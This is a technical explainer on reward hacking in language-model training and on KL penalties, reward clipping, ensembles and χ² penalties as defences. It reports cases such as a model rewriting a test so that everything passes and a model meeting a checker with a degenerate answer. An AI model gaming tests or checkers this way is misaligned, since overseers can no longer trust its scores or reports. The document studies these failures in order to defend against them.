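# KL penalties, reward clipping and reward-model ensembles as defences against reward hacking

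## Reward hacking and the three defences

In reinforcement learning, a system produces some behaviour, a scorer rates it, and an algorithm makes highly rated behaviour more likely. Reward hacking occurs when the system earns a better rating without doing what its designers wanted. The best-known early cases come from games. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) cite a boat in a racing game that spun in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the track. For language models, the problem has grown as developers use more reinforcement learning. According to Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, this training sometimes takes at least as much computing power as the initial training on large amounts of text.

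Three common defences against reward hacking can be applied without knowing which exploit the model has found. A KL penalty penalises the model for drifting away from a fixed earlier version. Reward clipping caps the reward. An ensemble uses several reward models instead of one. Researchers disagree about whether these defences fix reward hacking or only slow it.

### Training against a score

A language model can be treated as a *policy*, a probability distribution over the possible answers to a prompt. The *reference policy* is a fixed model, usually a copy of the model from the start of this training. During training, the algorithm samples answers from the policy, a scorer rates them, and the algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make better-rated answers more probable. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used algorithm, samples a group of answers to one prompt and subtracts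 the group's average score from each answer's score. It then raises the probability of answers above the average and lowers the rest. Baldo and colleagues used groups of 16. The algorithm doesn't check why an answer scored well, so if one of the 16 contains something that the scorer overrates, the update makes that answer more likely, and later batches contain more like it.

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) the scorer is a second neural network, the reward model, which learns to predict human choices. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. People saw two summaries of the same post and picked the better one. The reward model learned to predict their picks, and reinforcement learning then trained the summarising model to maximise the reward model's score. Reward models of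 this kind usually rest on the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The formula doesn't set a zero point or an upper limit for the scores, so a score of 10 is the network's extrapolation from many choices between pairs of answers, not a rating that a person gave.

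*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) uses the same training loop but replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as a comparison with the known answer to a mathematics problem or a set of tests for a computer program. The check avoids a reward model's errors about what people prefer, but it covers only what its author wrote into it. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this gap in a small environment. The model receives two files, one with an arithmetic puzzle and one with the test that checks the solution, and it may edit both. It can solve the puzzle, change the target number to match a sum it has already found, or rewrite the test so that everything passes.

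In either case the score is a *proxy reward*, a stand-in for the *true reward*, which is how good the answer is by the designers' standard. Designers use a proxy because they usually can't observe the true reward during training. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the scorer as a lossy compression, because it reduces the many aspects of quality to one number, so very different answers can receive the same score. For example, a check of only the last line may not distinguish a sound proof from a fabricated one. Some developers replace the human raters with a judge model. The proxy then approximates the raters' judgments, which are themselves an approximation of the true reward, and the judge adds its own blind spots.

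Even people often disagree about which output is better. In the summarisation project, the hired raters agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with each other on 73%. Optimising an imperfect score can still improve a model considerably. People preferred the summaries of the trained model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger that had learned only from written examples. The defences have to prevent exploitation of the score while keeping that improvement.

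### Reward hacking and overoptimisation

Here, *reward hacking* means raising the proxy reward in ways that leave the true reward unchanged or lower it. An *exploit* is a kind of answer that the proxy reward overrates and that the policy can learn to produce.

Instruction following supplies a clear case. In this kind of RLVR a prompt contains a request plus constraints that a program can check, for instance that the answer must include exactly five numbers. The reward is the share of constraints that the answer meets. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, trained models in five configurations, from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on this reward. Constraint satisfaction rose on average from 26.98 to 44.93 out of 100. The quality of the answers, which a strong judge model rated from 1 to 10, fell from 4.51 to 2.96. The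 same team also tested existing frontier models, and one of their answers shows what the checker lets through. Asked for an explanation containing exactly five numbers, DeepSeek V4 Pro returned "No. 0 1 2 3 4". The checker gave it full marks, and the judges gave it 2.00. Without the constraint the same model had written an explanation that earned 9.33. (That answer comes from an evaluation, not from the five training runs, and the quality ratings are themselves the work of models.)

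*Overoptimisation* is the stage of training in which the proxy reward still rises while the true reward falls. Baldo and colleagues trained a model to write short stories against a reward model that had learned from human preferences between stories, and used a separate creative-writing benchmark to estimate true quality. The reward model's score kept rising through the 200 training steps. The benchmark score peaked at 58.9 and had fallen to 54.8 by the end, when almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Any one of these stories may be good, but the reward model scores stories one at a time, so it doesn't penalise the policy for repeating itself across them.

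The two terms overlap but don't mean the same thing. An exploit can be present from the first step, or it can raise the score without changing quality, as Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*. Neither case produces the rise and fall seen in the story-writing run.

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy reward hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward. In their example, a robot should clean three equally important rooms but earns reward only for the attic. Cleaning only the attic gives a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1, while cleaning only the other two rooms gives a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 2. They prove that when all stochastic policies are allowed, any proxy that orders policies differently from the true reward is hackable, unless one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value.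 The proof shows that such a pair of policies exists, but not that training would move from one to the other. In *Countdown-Code*, only two of the eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning learned to cheat, and the others got better at the puzzles.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) sets a more practical threshold. It counts a policy that has optimised the proxy as reward hacking when its true reward is lower than that of the base policy it started from. Training that raises the true reward by less than it might have is therefore not reward hacking.

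### The KL penalty

The *KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a policy π and a reference policy π_ref it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi(y) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big]$$

To estimate the KL divergence, one samples answers from the policy, divides each answer's probability under the policy by its probability under the reference policy, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. If the two policies are identical, the result is 0. If the policy always gives a single answer that the reference policy gave one time in a hundred, the result is the natural logarithm of 100, about 4.6. The KL divergence grows when the policy favours answers that the reference policy rarely gave, but it is barely affected by answers that the policy has dropped.

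The defence subtracts this quantity from the reward, with a weight β:

$$\text{objective} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(y)\big] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The policy can still move towards higher scores, but the KL penalty grows as the policy moves further from the model it started as. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for including the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are most reliable.

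Practice has varied on how strong to make the KL penalty. According to Lambert's *Lecture 10*, from a course on post-training, the first work to apply RLHF to language models chose a target distance and used a controller to raise the penalty coefficient, β, whenever the policy overshot it. Later recipes mostly settled on a small fixed value, and the open-source training code open-instruct uses 0.05. Yoon and colleagues used 0.001 in their instruction-following runs, so those models lost answer quality even with a KL penalty, though a weak one. Values of β from different projects are hard to compare because β sets how much reward is subtracted per unit of KL divergence, and every scorer has its own reward scale.

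### Clipping and ensembles

*Reward clipping* cuts the score off at a limit c:

$$r_{\mathrm{clip}}(y) = \min\big(r(y),\, c\big)$$

Reward clipping counts any score above a limit as the limit, so the policy gains nothing by pushing an answer further beyond it. Some versions also cut off very low scores. A *bounded reward* applies the limit gradually by passing the score through a function such as a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off at a ceiling. PPO, the algorithm that the summarisation project used, has a different kind of clipping, which limits how much a single update can change the policy's probabilities and does not change the rewards.

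An *ensemble* combines the scores of k reward models or judges into one, most simply as the average or the minimum:

$$r_{\mathrm{mean}}(y) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i(y) \qquad \text{or} \qquad r_{\min}(y) = \min_i \, r_i(y)$$

An ensemble combines several reward models' scores for an answer, for example by taking their average or their minimum. If three models give an answer 9, 8 and 1, the average is 6 and the minimum is 1, so under the minimum a single low score is enough to keep the reward low. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends three to five reward models, on the ground that each has different blind spots and an exploit that works on one will rarely work on all. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes ensembling as a common heuristic. The defence depends on the models having different blind spots. If every model makes the same mistake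 on the same answer, a *shared error*, neither the average nor the minimum removes it.

### What "black-box" means, and a test for "treating symptoms"

These are *black-box mitigations*, which use only scores and probabilities and require no knowledge of which feature of an answer the policy is exploiting. They may still require access to the models, as a KL penalty does, because it uses the exact probabilities that two models give to every answer. A *targeted mitigation* first identifies the exploit, or the feature behind it, and then acts on it. One example is subtracting points for length. Another is the remedy of Baldo and colleagues, in which a second language model reads training answers and writes penalties for the habits it finds.

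Black-box mitigations don't require knowledge of the exploit, so they apply equally to exploits that nobody has noticed. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) observe in *MONA* that developers mostly deal with reward hacking by "patching", which means noticing bad behaviour and changing the reward so that it no longer favours that behaviour. Patching works only if somebody can detect the behaviour. The main complaint about black-box mitigations is also that they don't use knowledge of the exploit. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) object in *IR³* that such techniques "operate globally without knowledge of which features cause hacking".

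One criticism of these defences is that they treat the symptoms of reward hacking. To test this, we can ask whether a defence changes which behaviour the reward function overrates or only limits how far the policy moves towards that behaviour.

One can test each defence on fixed answers by scoring a good answer and an exploit with and without the defence, and checking whether the exploit still scores higher. A KL penalty leaves the reward model unchanged, while an ensemble replaces it, so there is no reason to expect the same result for all three defences.

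Another check is to plot true reward against KL divergence from the reference policy during training, as *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) did. If a run with the defence follows the same curve as a run without it but stops earlier, the defence has only limited how far the policy moves from the reference. The defence has changed which policy training reaches if true reward is higher at the same KL divergence.

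A defence that fails the test can still be useful if it halts optimisation before the true reward falls. Keeping the policy close to its starting point also doesn't guarantee safety. Wahi argues that a policy can move far from that point and still be where the scorer is accurate, while a small shift can greatly raise the probability of an exploit that was nearby.

### An example with three answers

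A toy case makes it possible to calculate what each defence does. Suppose that one prompt has only three kinds of answer:

| Answer | Reference probability | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 0.099 | 2 | 2 |
| Exploit | 0.001 | 10 | −5 |

The proxy reward equals the true reward for the ordinary and the good answer but is badly wrong for the exploit. Since the reference policy produces the exploit once in a thousand answers, a developer who checked the scorer on a few hundred samples would probably find no errors. The true reward of the reference policy is the average of the last column, weighted by the probabilities: 0.90 × 0 + 0.099 × 2 + 0.001 × (−5) = 0.193. Under the definition in *Correlated Proxies*, a policy trained on this proxy reward is reward hacking once its true reward drops below 0.193.

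## What theory says about the KL penalty

### The best policy under the penalty

For a fixed reward and a fixed β, the objective "reward minus β times KL divergence" has an exact solution. The best policy gives each answer y the probability

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Z is the sum of the numerators and makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why nothing beats this policy, solve the formula for r(y) and put the result into the objective. The terms containing the reference policy cancel, leaving

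$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta \log Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

Z does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

Ideal training multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the KL penalty, then rescales the results so they sum to one. One extra point of reward multiplies an answer's weight by about 2.7 at β = 1 and by about 1.3 at β = 4. When β is very large, the policy stays close to the reference. As β approaches zero, all the probability moves to the highest-scoring answer.

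Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the best policy is the posterior. If the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and β = 1, the best policy is the reference policy conditioned on the text being inoffensive, which is a sensible goal. Without the penalty, the best policy would produce only the highest-scoring text, even if the reward were perfect. The collapse that Stiennon and colleagues wanted the penalty to discourage can therefore happen without reward hacking.

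On the Bayesian reading, reward hacking is a fault in the target distribution. Korbak and colleagues distinguish this kind of failure, in which the target misdescribes what the designers want, from a failure of training to reach the target. The Bayesian update treats the score as evidence, so a wrong score produces a wrong target even though the update itself is correct.

### The three-answer example

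In the three-answer example, the proxy rewards of the ordinary answer, the good answer and the exploit are 0, 2 and 10. At β = 1 the weights are 0.90 × 1 = 0.90, 0.099 × e² = 0.73 and 0.001 × e¹⁰ = 22.03. Their sum is 23.66, so the exploit makes up 22.03 / 23.66, or 93%, of the answers. The same calculation for other values of β gives the following table, with KL divergence in nats (units based on the natural logarithm).

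| β | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | Average proxy reward | Average true reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 90.0% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 4 | 83.7% | 15.2% | 1.1% | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 68.3% | 20.4% | 11.3% | 1.53 | −0.15 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 3.8% | 3.1% | 93.1% | 9.37 | −4.59 | 6.21 |

A strong enough penalty prevents training from lowering the true reward, but it leaves very little improvement. The true reward peaks at about 0.247, at β ≈ 4.2, which is 0.054 above the reference policy. Always giving the good answer would earn 2. If the scorer had rated the exploit correctly at −5, training at β = 1 would have reached a true reward of 0.90. Below β ≈ 2.75, the true reward ends up lower than the reference policy's, which counts as reward hacking under the definition in *Correlated Proxies*.

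Even at β = 4, the exploit's probability grows by a factor of 11, while the good answer's grows by a factor of only 1.5. This comparison is the fixed-answer test from the previous section, and the KL penalty fails it at every β. Changing β changes the size of the multipliers, but exp(r/β) rises with r for every β, so the answer with the highest proxy reward always gets the largest multiplier.

One might hope that a rarer exploit would be safe. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, study a simple model that makes the dependence on rarity easy to calculate. The reference policy produces bad outputs with total probability ε, and the scorer overrates them by a margin γ above the good output. In the notation used here, the bad outputs make up at least half of all answers once

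$$\beta \le \frac{\gamma}{\log\big((1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon\big)}$$

With a margin of 10, bad outputs take over at β ≈ 1.45 if they start at one in a thousand, and at β ≈ 0.72 if they start at one in a million. Making them a thousand times rarer only halves the β at which the policy collapses, because that β depends on the logarithm of their starting frequency.

Rarity also makes the damage hard to forecast. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* derives the change in true reward v under the best policy as a covariance over the reference policy's own answers:

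$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[v] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[v] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left(v,\; \frac{e^{r/\beta}}{Z}\right)$$

True reward rises if the answers that receive large multipliers tend to be good. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* turns this into an estimator that forecasts the result of training from samples of the untrained model. The forecast converges to the right value with enough samples. But in the three-answer example, a set of 200 samples contains no exploit 82% of the time, and a typical set without one forecasts a true reward of about 0.90 at β = 1, when the actual value is −4.59.

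In the same paper's experiments on safety and summarisation, the standard training algorithms PPO and GRPO fell well short of the reward that the formula allows at a given KL divergence. The much simpler method of drawing many answers and keeping the best one came close. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) makes the general point that limiting results of this kind are only suggestive of what happens in practice, and that stopping a run early also limits KL divergence without an explicit penalty.

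The shortfall can help the developer. GRPO reinforces only answers that it has sampled. With 16 answers per group, an exploit that occurs in one answer in a thousand turns up in about one group in 63. An exploit that occurs in one answer in a million turns up in about one group in 62,500, so a short run may never sample it. The formula describes the policy that training would eventually reach, not how training gets there, and some of the protection that developers get in practice may come from never reaching that policy.

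### A limit on distance, not direction

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out what the KL penalty guarantees when the reward is an automatic check that returns 0 or 1. They assume that the check accepts every correct answer but also some incorrect ones, which they call hacks. Training starts at the reference policy, where the check accepts a share p₀ of answers. Idealised gradient training never lowers the penalised objective, and the acceptance rate can't exceed 1, so the KL divergence K stays below a ceiling:

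$$K \le \frac{1 - p_0}{\beta}$$

A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, then limits how far the probability of a hack, h, can move from its value under the reference policy:

$$|h - h_{\mathrm{ref}}| \le \sqrt{K/2}$$

These bounds guarantee that hacks stay rare if they are rare under the reference policy and the KL divergence from that policy is small. If the reference policy already hacks often, a small KL divergence does not guarantee that hacks will be rare.

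A tight guarantee also requires a penalty so strong that training achieves little. Suppose the check accepts half of the reference policy's answers. To guarantee that the hack probability changes by no more than 10 percentage points, K must be at most 0.02, which the first bound ensures only if β is at least 25. At β = 25, the best policy raises the acceptance rate from 50% to about 51%. At β = 0.1, a hundred times the value that Yoon and colleagues used, the first bound allows 5 nats, and the second then places no limit on the hack probability. These are worst-case bounds, and actual changes can be far smaller. In the three-answer example at β = 2, Pinsker's inequality permits a rise of 50 percentage points, but the exploit's probability rises by 11.

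Moya and colleagues argue that the KL penalty limits how much the policy changes, but doesn't ensure that the change reduces hacks or increases correct answers. They prove that no method can guarantee both outcomes using only the records of training against the check. For any labelling of the accepted answers as "correct" or "hack", swapping the two labels leaves the check's scores unchanged. Training therefore produces the same records, and a method that relies on them makes the same updates. But an update that reduces hacks under one labelling reduces correct answers under the other. The KL penalty depends on the policy and the reference policy, and neither contains the missing labels.

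This result rules out a guarantee that covers every possible labelling. A KL penalty could still work well on a particular task, and a developer usually knows something about which labellings are plausible. The closed-form solution also provides an argument for the penalty. With a 0-or-1 reward, every accepted answer to a prompt gets the same multiplier, exp(1/β). At the exact optimum, hacks therefore become more common only in proportion to correct answers, and their share of the accepted answers to that prompt is the same as under the reference policy.

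Actual training can change that proportion along the way, because all answers share the same network weights. Moya and colleagues identify two mechanisms that increase the hacked share when there is no penalty. Hacks contribute to each update in proportion to how often they already occur, and an update that raises the probability of correct answers relative to rejected ones may raise the probability of hacks even more. In their simplest example, one correct answer, one hack and one rejected answer each have a separate parameter, and the hacked share grows whenever the hack is more probable than the correct answer.

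In the three-answer example, the damage comes instead from the scorer giving the exploit 10 and the good answer 2. If the scorer has no upper limit, that gap can be arbitrarily large, and then even the bound on distance stops being useful.

### Rare errors of enormous size

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, ask whether a KL penalty can still secure good outcomes when the scorer occasionally makes enormous errors. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They write the proxy reward U as the sum of the true reward V and an error X:

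$$U = V + X$$

The answer depends on how quickly large values become rare under the reference policy. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential:

$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{tx} \Pr(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0$$

A distribution that is not heavy-tailed is light-tailed. The normal distribution, which human heights roughly follow, has light tails. Financial returns have heavy tails, so one day's gain or loss can exceed the net change over the rest of the year.

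Their Theorem 1 concerns any heavy-tailed distribution Q with a finite mean. For every target M, however high, and every KL budget ε, however small, there is a distribution P with

$$\mathbb{E}_P[X] > M \quad \text{and} \quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) < \varepsilon$$

The proof constructs P by picking a high threshold t and raising the probability of exceeding it to c/t. Values above t are larger than t, so this adds roughly c or more to the mean. The KL cost is about

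$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{\Pr_Q(X > t)}$$

Under a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than the threshold t, so its product with c/t goes to zero as t rises.

Suppose scores have a heavy tail, with a probability of 1/t³ of exceeding t, and the goal is to raise the average score by at least 10. Moving 1% of answers above a score of 1,000 achieves this with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. Moving 0.001% of answers above a score of 1,000,000 achieves it with 0.0003 nats. Under an exponential tail, where the probability of exceeding t is e⁻ᵗ, each of these moves requires about 10 nats, because extreme scores are so improbable that moving fewer answers to higher scores doesn't reduce the divergence.

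Theorem 2 is the converse for light tails. If the KL divergence is bounded, so is the mean, and the mean approaches the reference mean as the KL divergence goes to zero. Theorem 3 extends the heavy-tailed result to language models. A model writes by appending one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the score depends only on the finished text, so for any suitable distribution over texts there is a policy that produces it.

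Together these results show that if the true reward is light-tailed and errors make the proxy reward heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high proxy reward, almost no KL divergence and a true reward no better than the reference policy's. Such a policy behaves normally nearly all the time but very rarely produces a text with an extremely high proxy score. The closed-form solution does not apply here, because Z is infinite at every β for a heavy-tailed reward and no best policy exists.

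Theorem 4 gives the favourable case. If V and X are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and V has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty makes the true reward grow without limit:

$$\lim_{\beta \to 0^+} \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[V] = \infty$$

The multiplier exp((V + X)/β) splits into exp(V/β) times exp(X/β). Because V and X are independent, the best policy favours high V just as it would if the scorer made no errors, as long as Z stays finite. The errors waste some of the KL budget but don't pull the policy towards bad answers.

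Kwa and colleagues get similar results for optimisation that keeps only the answers whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, so the problem is not specific to KL divergence. If the errors are heavy-tailed and meet somewhat stricter conditions on their tails, the average true reward of the remaining answers falls back to the average for all answers as the threshold rises.

### Are real reward models heavy-tailed?

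To check for heavy-tailed scores, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 short texts written by a chat model, Llama 7B-chat. The small model's scores on random tokens looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores on the chat model's texts. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with an outlier that might indicate a heavy tail.

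Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so the researchers also searched for high-scoring token sequences with a method developed for attacking chat models. The best sequence scored only 2.24, and the chat model would almost never have written it. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would incur 13.35 nats of KL divergence and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. Such a small gain for so much divergence suggests that catastrophic Goodhart isn't possible with this reward model.

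This is decent evidence about two reward models from a few years ago, but it says less about the broader question. The tests measured the tail of the proxy reward, which is the sum of the true reward and the error, rather than the tail of the error alone. A light tail in that sum still makes heavy-tailed errors unlikely. The search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. A score for profit, or for anything else with heavy tails, could behave differently.

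Even a light tail isn't enough. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that true reward fell during optimisation, which Theorem 4 appears to rule out if reward models have light tails. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the independence assumption fails, because the features of an answer that cause large errors may also make it bad. This happens in the three-answer example. There are only three possible scores, so the tails are very light, but the only error is on the worst answer, and at β = 1 the policy collapses onto that answer.

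Weaker assumptions than independence don't rescue the theorem. In a counterexample from the paper, V follows a standard normal distribution. The scorer is exact when V lies outside the range from −1 to 1, and inside that range it adds normally distributed noise with a variance of 4. The errors average zero at every level of true quality, so the scorer is unbiased. Yet the very highest scores come almost entirely from mediocre answers with lucky noise, and the true reward of top-scoring answers stops growing. (The paper gives its limit as 0. Working it through gives 1, the upper edge of the noisy range, which supports the same conclusion.)

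Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. If scores run from 0 to 10, a policy can't raise its average by 1 without changing at least a tenth of its answers, so an exploit it uses very rarely can't raise the average much. The limit must apply to each answer's score. If the designer instead caps the *average* reward with a function that levels off, a few enormous scores can bring the result near its ceiling. The policy can then best improve its objective by reducing the KL divergence, and the true reward returns to the reference policy's level.

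They also warn that limiting rewards can introduce new errors. For example, a stock-trading system with capped rewards would have no incentive to pursue gains or avoid losses beyond the cap. In Atari games, by contrast, researchers routinely clip score changes to the range from −1 to 1 without this problem.

### Charging more for rare answers: the χ² divergence

The KL penalty is lenient towards rare exploits because it takes the logarithm of the probability ratio. The χ² divergence (chi-squared) uses the ratio itself:

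$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right] - 1$$

Suppose that a policy moves 10% of its answers to an exploit and reduces all the others in proportion. If the exploit had a reference probability of 0.001, the KL divergence is 0.1 × log(100) + 0.9 × log(0.9/0.999) = 0.37 nats. The χ² divergence is 0.1²/0.001 + 0.9²/0.999 − 1 = 9.8. The gap widens quickly as the exploit gets rarer:

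| Reference probability of the exploit | KL divergence | χ² divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.37 | 9.8 |
| 0.000001 | 1.06 | about 10,000 |

Making the exploit a thousand times rarer roughly triples the KL charge and multiplies the χ² charge by a thousand. (Some authors put a factor of ½ in front of the χ² divergence, which turns 9.8 into 4.9.)

With a χ² penalty in the three-answer example, the best policy multiplies an answer's probability by an amount that grows in a straight line with its reward, not exponentially:

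$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} = 1 + \frac{r(y) - \bar r}{2\beta}$$

Here r̄ is the average proxy reward under the reference policy, 0.208, and the formula holds as long as no probability would become negative. At β = 0.5 the exploit's probability grows by a factor of 10.8, about as much as under a KL penalty at β = 4. But the good answer's probability grows by a factor of 2.8, compared with 1.5 under KL, and the true reward is 0.50, compared with 0.25. The difference is much larger when each penalty is at its best setting, with a true reward of 1.66 for χ² and 0.247 for KL. The χ² penalty still ranks the exploit above the good answer, so it fails the fixed-answer test too. It does better because the exploit is a hundred times rarer than the good answer under the reference policy, and it would do nothing useful if those probabilities were swapped.

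Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak. They study training on a fixed set of human comparisons between the reference policy's answers. If the true reward lies between 0 and R, a KL penalty allows the best policy to multiply an answer's probability by up to about exp(R/β). Adding a χ² term lowers this limit to about 1 + R/β. When R/β is 10, the limits are about 22,000 and 11.

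The χ² divergence also has a direct connection to the accuracy of a reward model. Such a model learns from the reference policy's answers, so its average squared error on those answers is what training data can keep small. A standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) converts this into a limit on the error r̂ − r under a new policy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\,|\hat r - r| \;\le\; \sqrt{\big(1 + D_{\chi^2}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[(\hat r - r)^2\big]}$$

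In the three-answer example at β = 2, the KL divergence is only 0.49, which looks harmless. The χ² divergence of the same policy is 12.6, so by the inequality the proxy reward can overstate the true reward by at most 1.75. The actual overstatement is 1.69, so the χ² divergence indicated the risk accurately.

Huang and colleagues build this into an algorithm, χPO, which modifies direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO is a common method that inverts the closed-form solution to express the reward through the log-ratio between policy and reference policy, so it can train the policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. χPO replaces that log-ratio, log z, with z + log z, which amounts to penalising χ² and KL divergence together. The KL term is needed because a pure χ² penalty can push some probabilities to exactly zero, and the solution then can't be inverted.

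Their main theorem compares the learned policy π̂ with any other policy π′. With a suitable β and n human comparisons, the shortfall in true reward J satisfies, up to constants,

$$J(\pi') - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi')\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}, \qquad C(\pi') = 1 + D_{\chi^2}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

V limits the range of rewards that the policies can represent, |Π| is the number of candidate policies, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The important quantity is C(π′), which measures how well the reference policy's answers cover the policy π′. In the three-answer example, a policy that always gives the good answer has C = 1/0.099, or about 10, and one that always gives the exploit has C = 1,000. Under the guarantee, the amount of data needed to compete with the good policy depends on that policy's own C of about 10. In earlier analyses of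 DPO and similar methods, the data requirement depends on the worst-covered policy that the model could represent, so the exploit policy's C of 1,000 matters even though nobody wants that policy. Huang and colleagues also construct a case in which no β makes DPO competitive, because with every value DPO either overoptimises or stays too close to the reference.

Since the reference policy has C = 1, the theorem also implies that, given enough data, χPO can't end up much worse than the reference policy. This is close to a guarantee against reward hacking as *Correlated Proxies* defines it, and no KL penalty has a comparable result. *Correlated Proxies* also tests χ² penalties against known exploits.

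The factor e²ᴿ is about 22,000 for rewards between 0 and 5, so the theorem shows how the data requirement grows but is little help in estimating how many comparisons a real project needs. The best β depends on quantities that the developer doesn't know, and Huang and colleagues say that it is unclear how to choose it from data. The theorem also depends heavily on the assumption that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula applied to the true reward. Under that assumption, all error comes from having too few comparisons, so collecting more would remove it. But if raters consistently prefer longer answers or a confident tone, the labels will contain that preference, and collecting more comparisons won't remove it.

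A χ² penalty is no better than a KL penalty at distinguishing exploits from other rare answers. It too depends only on the policy and the reference policy, so the label-swapping argument of Moya and colleagues applies to it unchanged. The penalty for moving a tenth of the answers to a one-in-a-million exploit is about 10,000, exactly the same as for moving them to a one-in-a-million correct proof.

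## What theory says about clipping and ensembles

Clipping and ensembles replace the score r(y) with a new one but, unlike a KL penalty, do not limit how far the policy moves. Developers usually combine them with a KL penalty, so the closed-form solution from the previous section still applies, with the new score in place of the old one.

### Two kinds of clipping

Reward clipping became common in game-playing agents for reasons unrelated to reward hacking. Mnih and colleagues (2015), in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, trained agents on 49 Atari games whose scores differ greatly in scale. A point in Pong counts as 1, while a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can be worth 1,600. During training they clipped positive rewards to 1 and negative rewards to −1, which kept the updates at a similar size and let one learning rate work for every game. They acknowledged that an agent trained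 this way can't distinguish large rewards from small ones. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, it gains as much from eating a pellet as from eating a ghost. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, warn that clipping can lead to qualitatively different behaviour and propose rescaling the learning targets instead.

In RLHF, the usual version cuts the reward model's score to the range from −c to c and subtracts the KL charge afterwards, so the charge itself has no ceiling. *ODIN* (2024), a study of models that learn to write longer answers because the reward model favours length, describes this next to the clipping in PPO, and the two are easy to confuse. PPO works with the ratio between an answer's probability under the current policy and its probability under the policy that sampled it:

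$$\min\left\{\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\right\}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y)}$$

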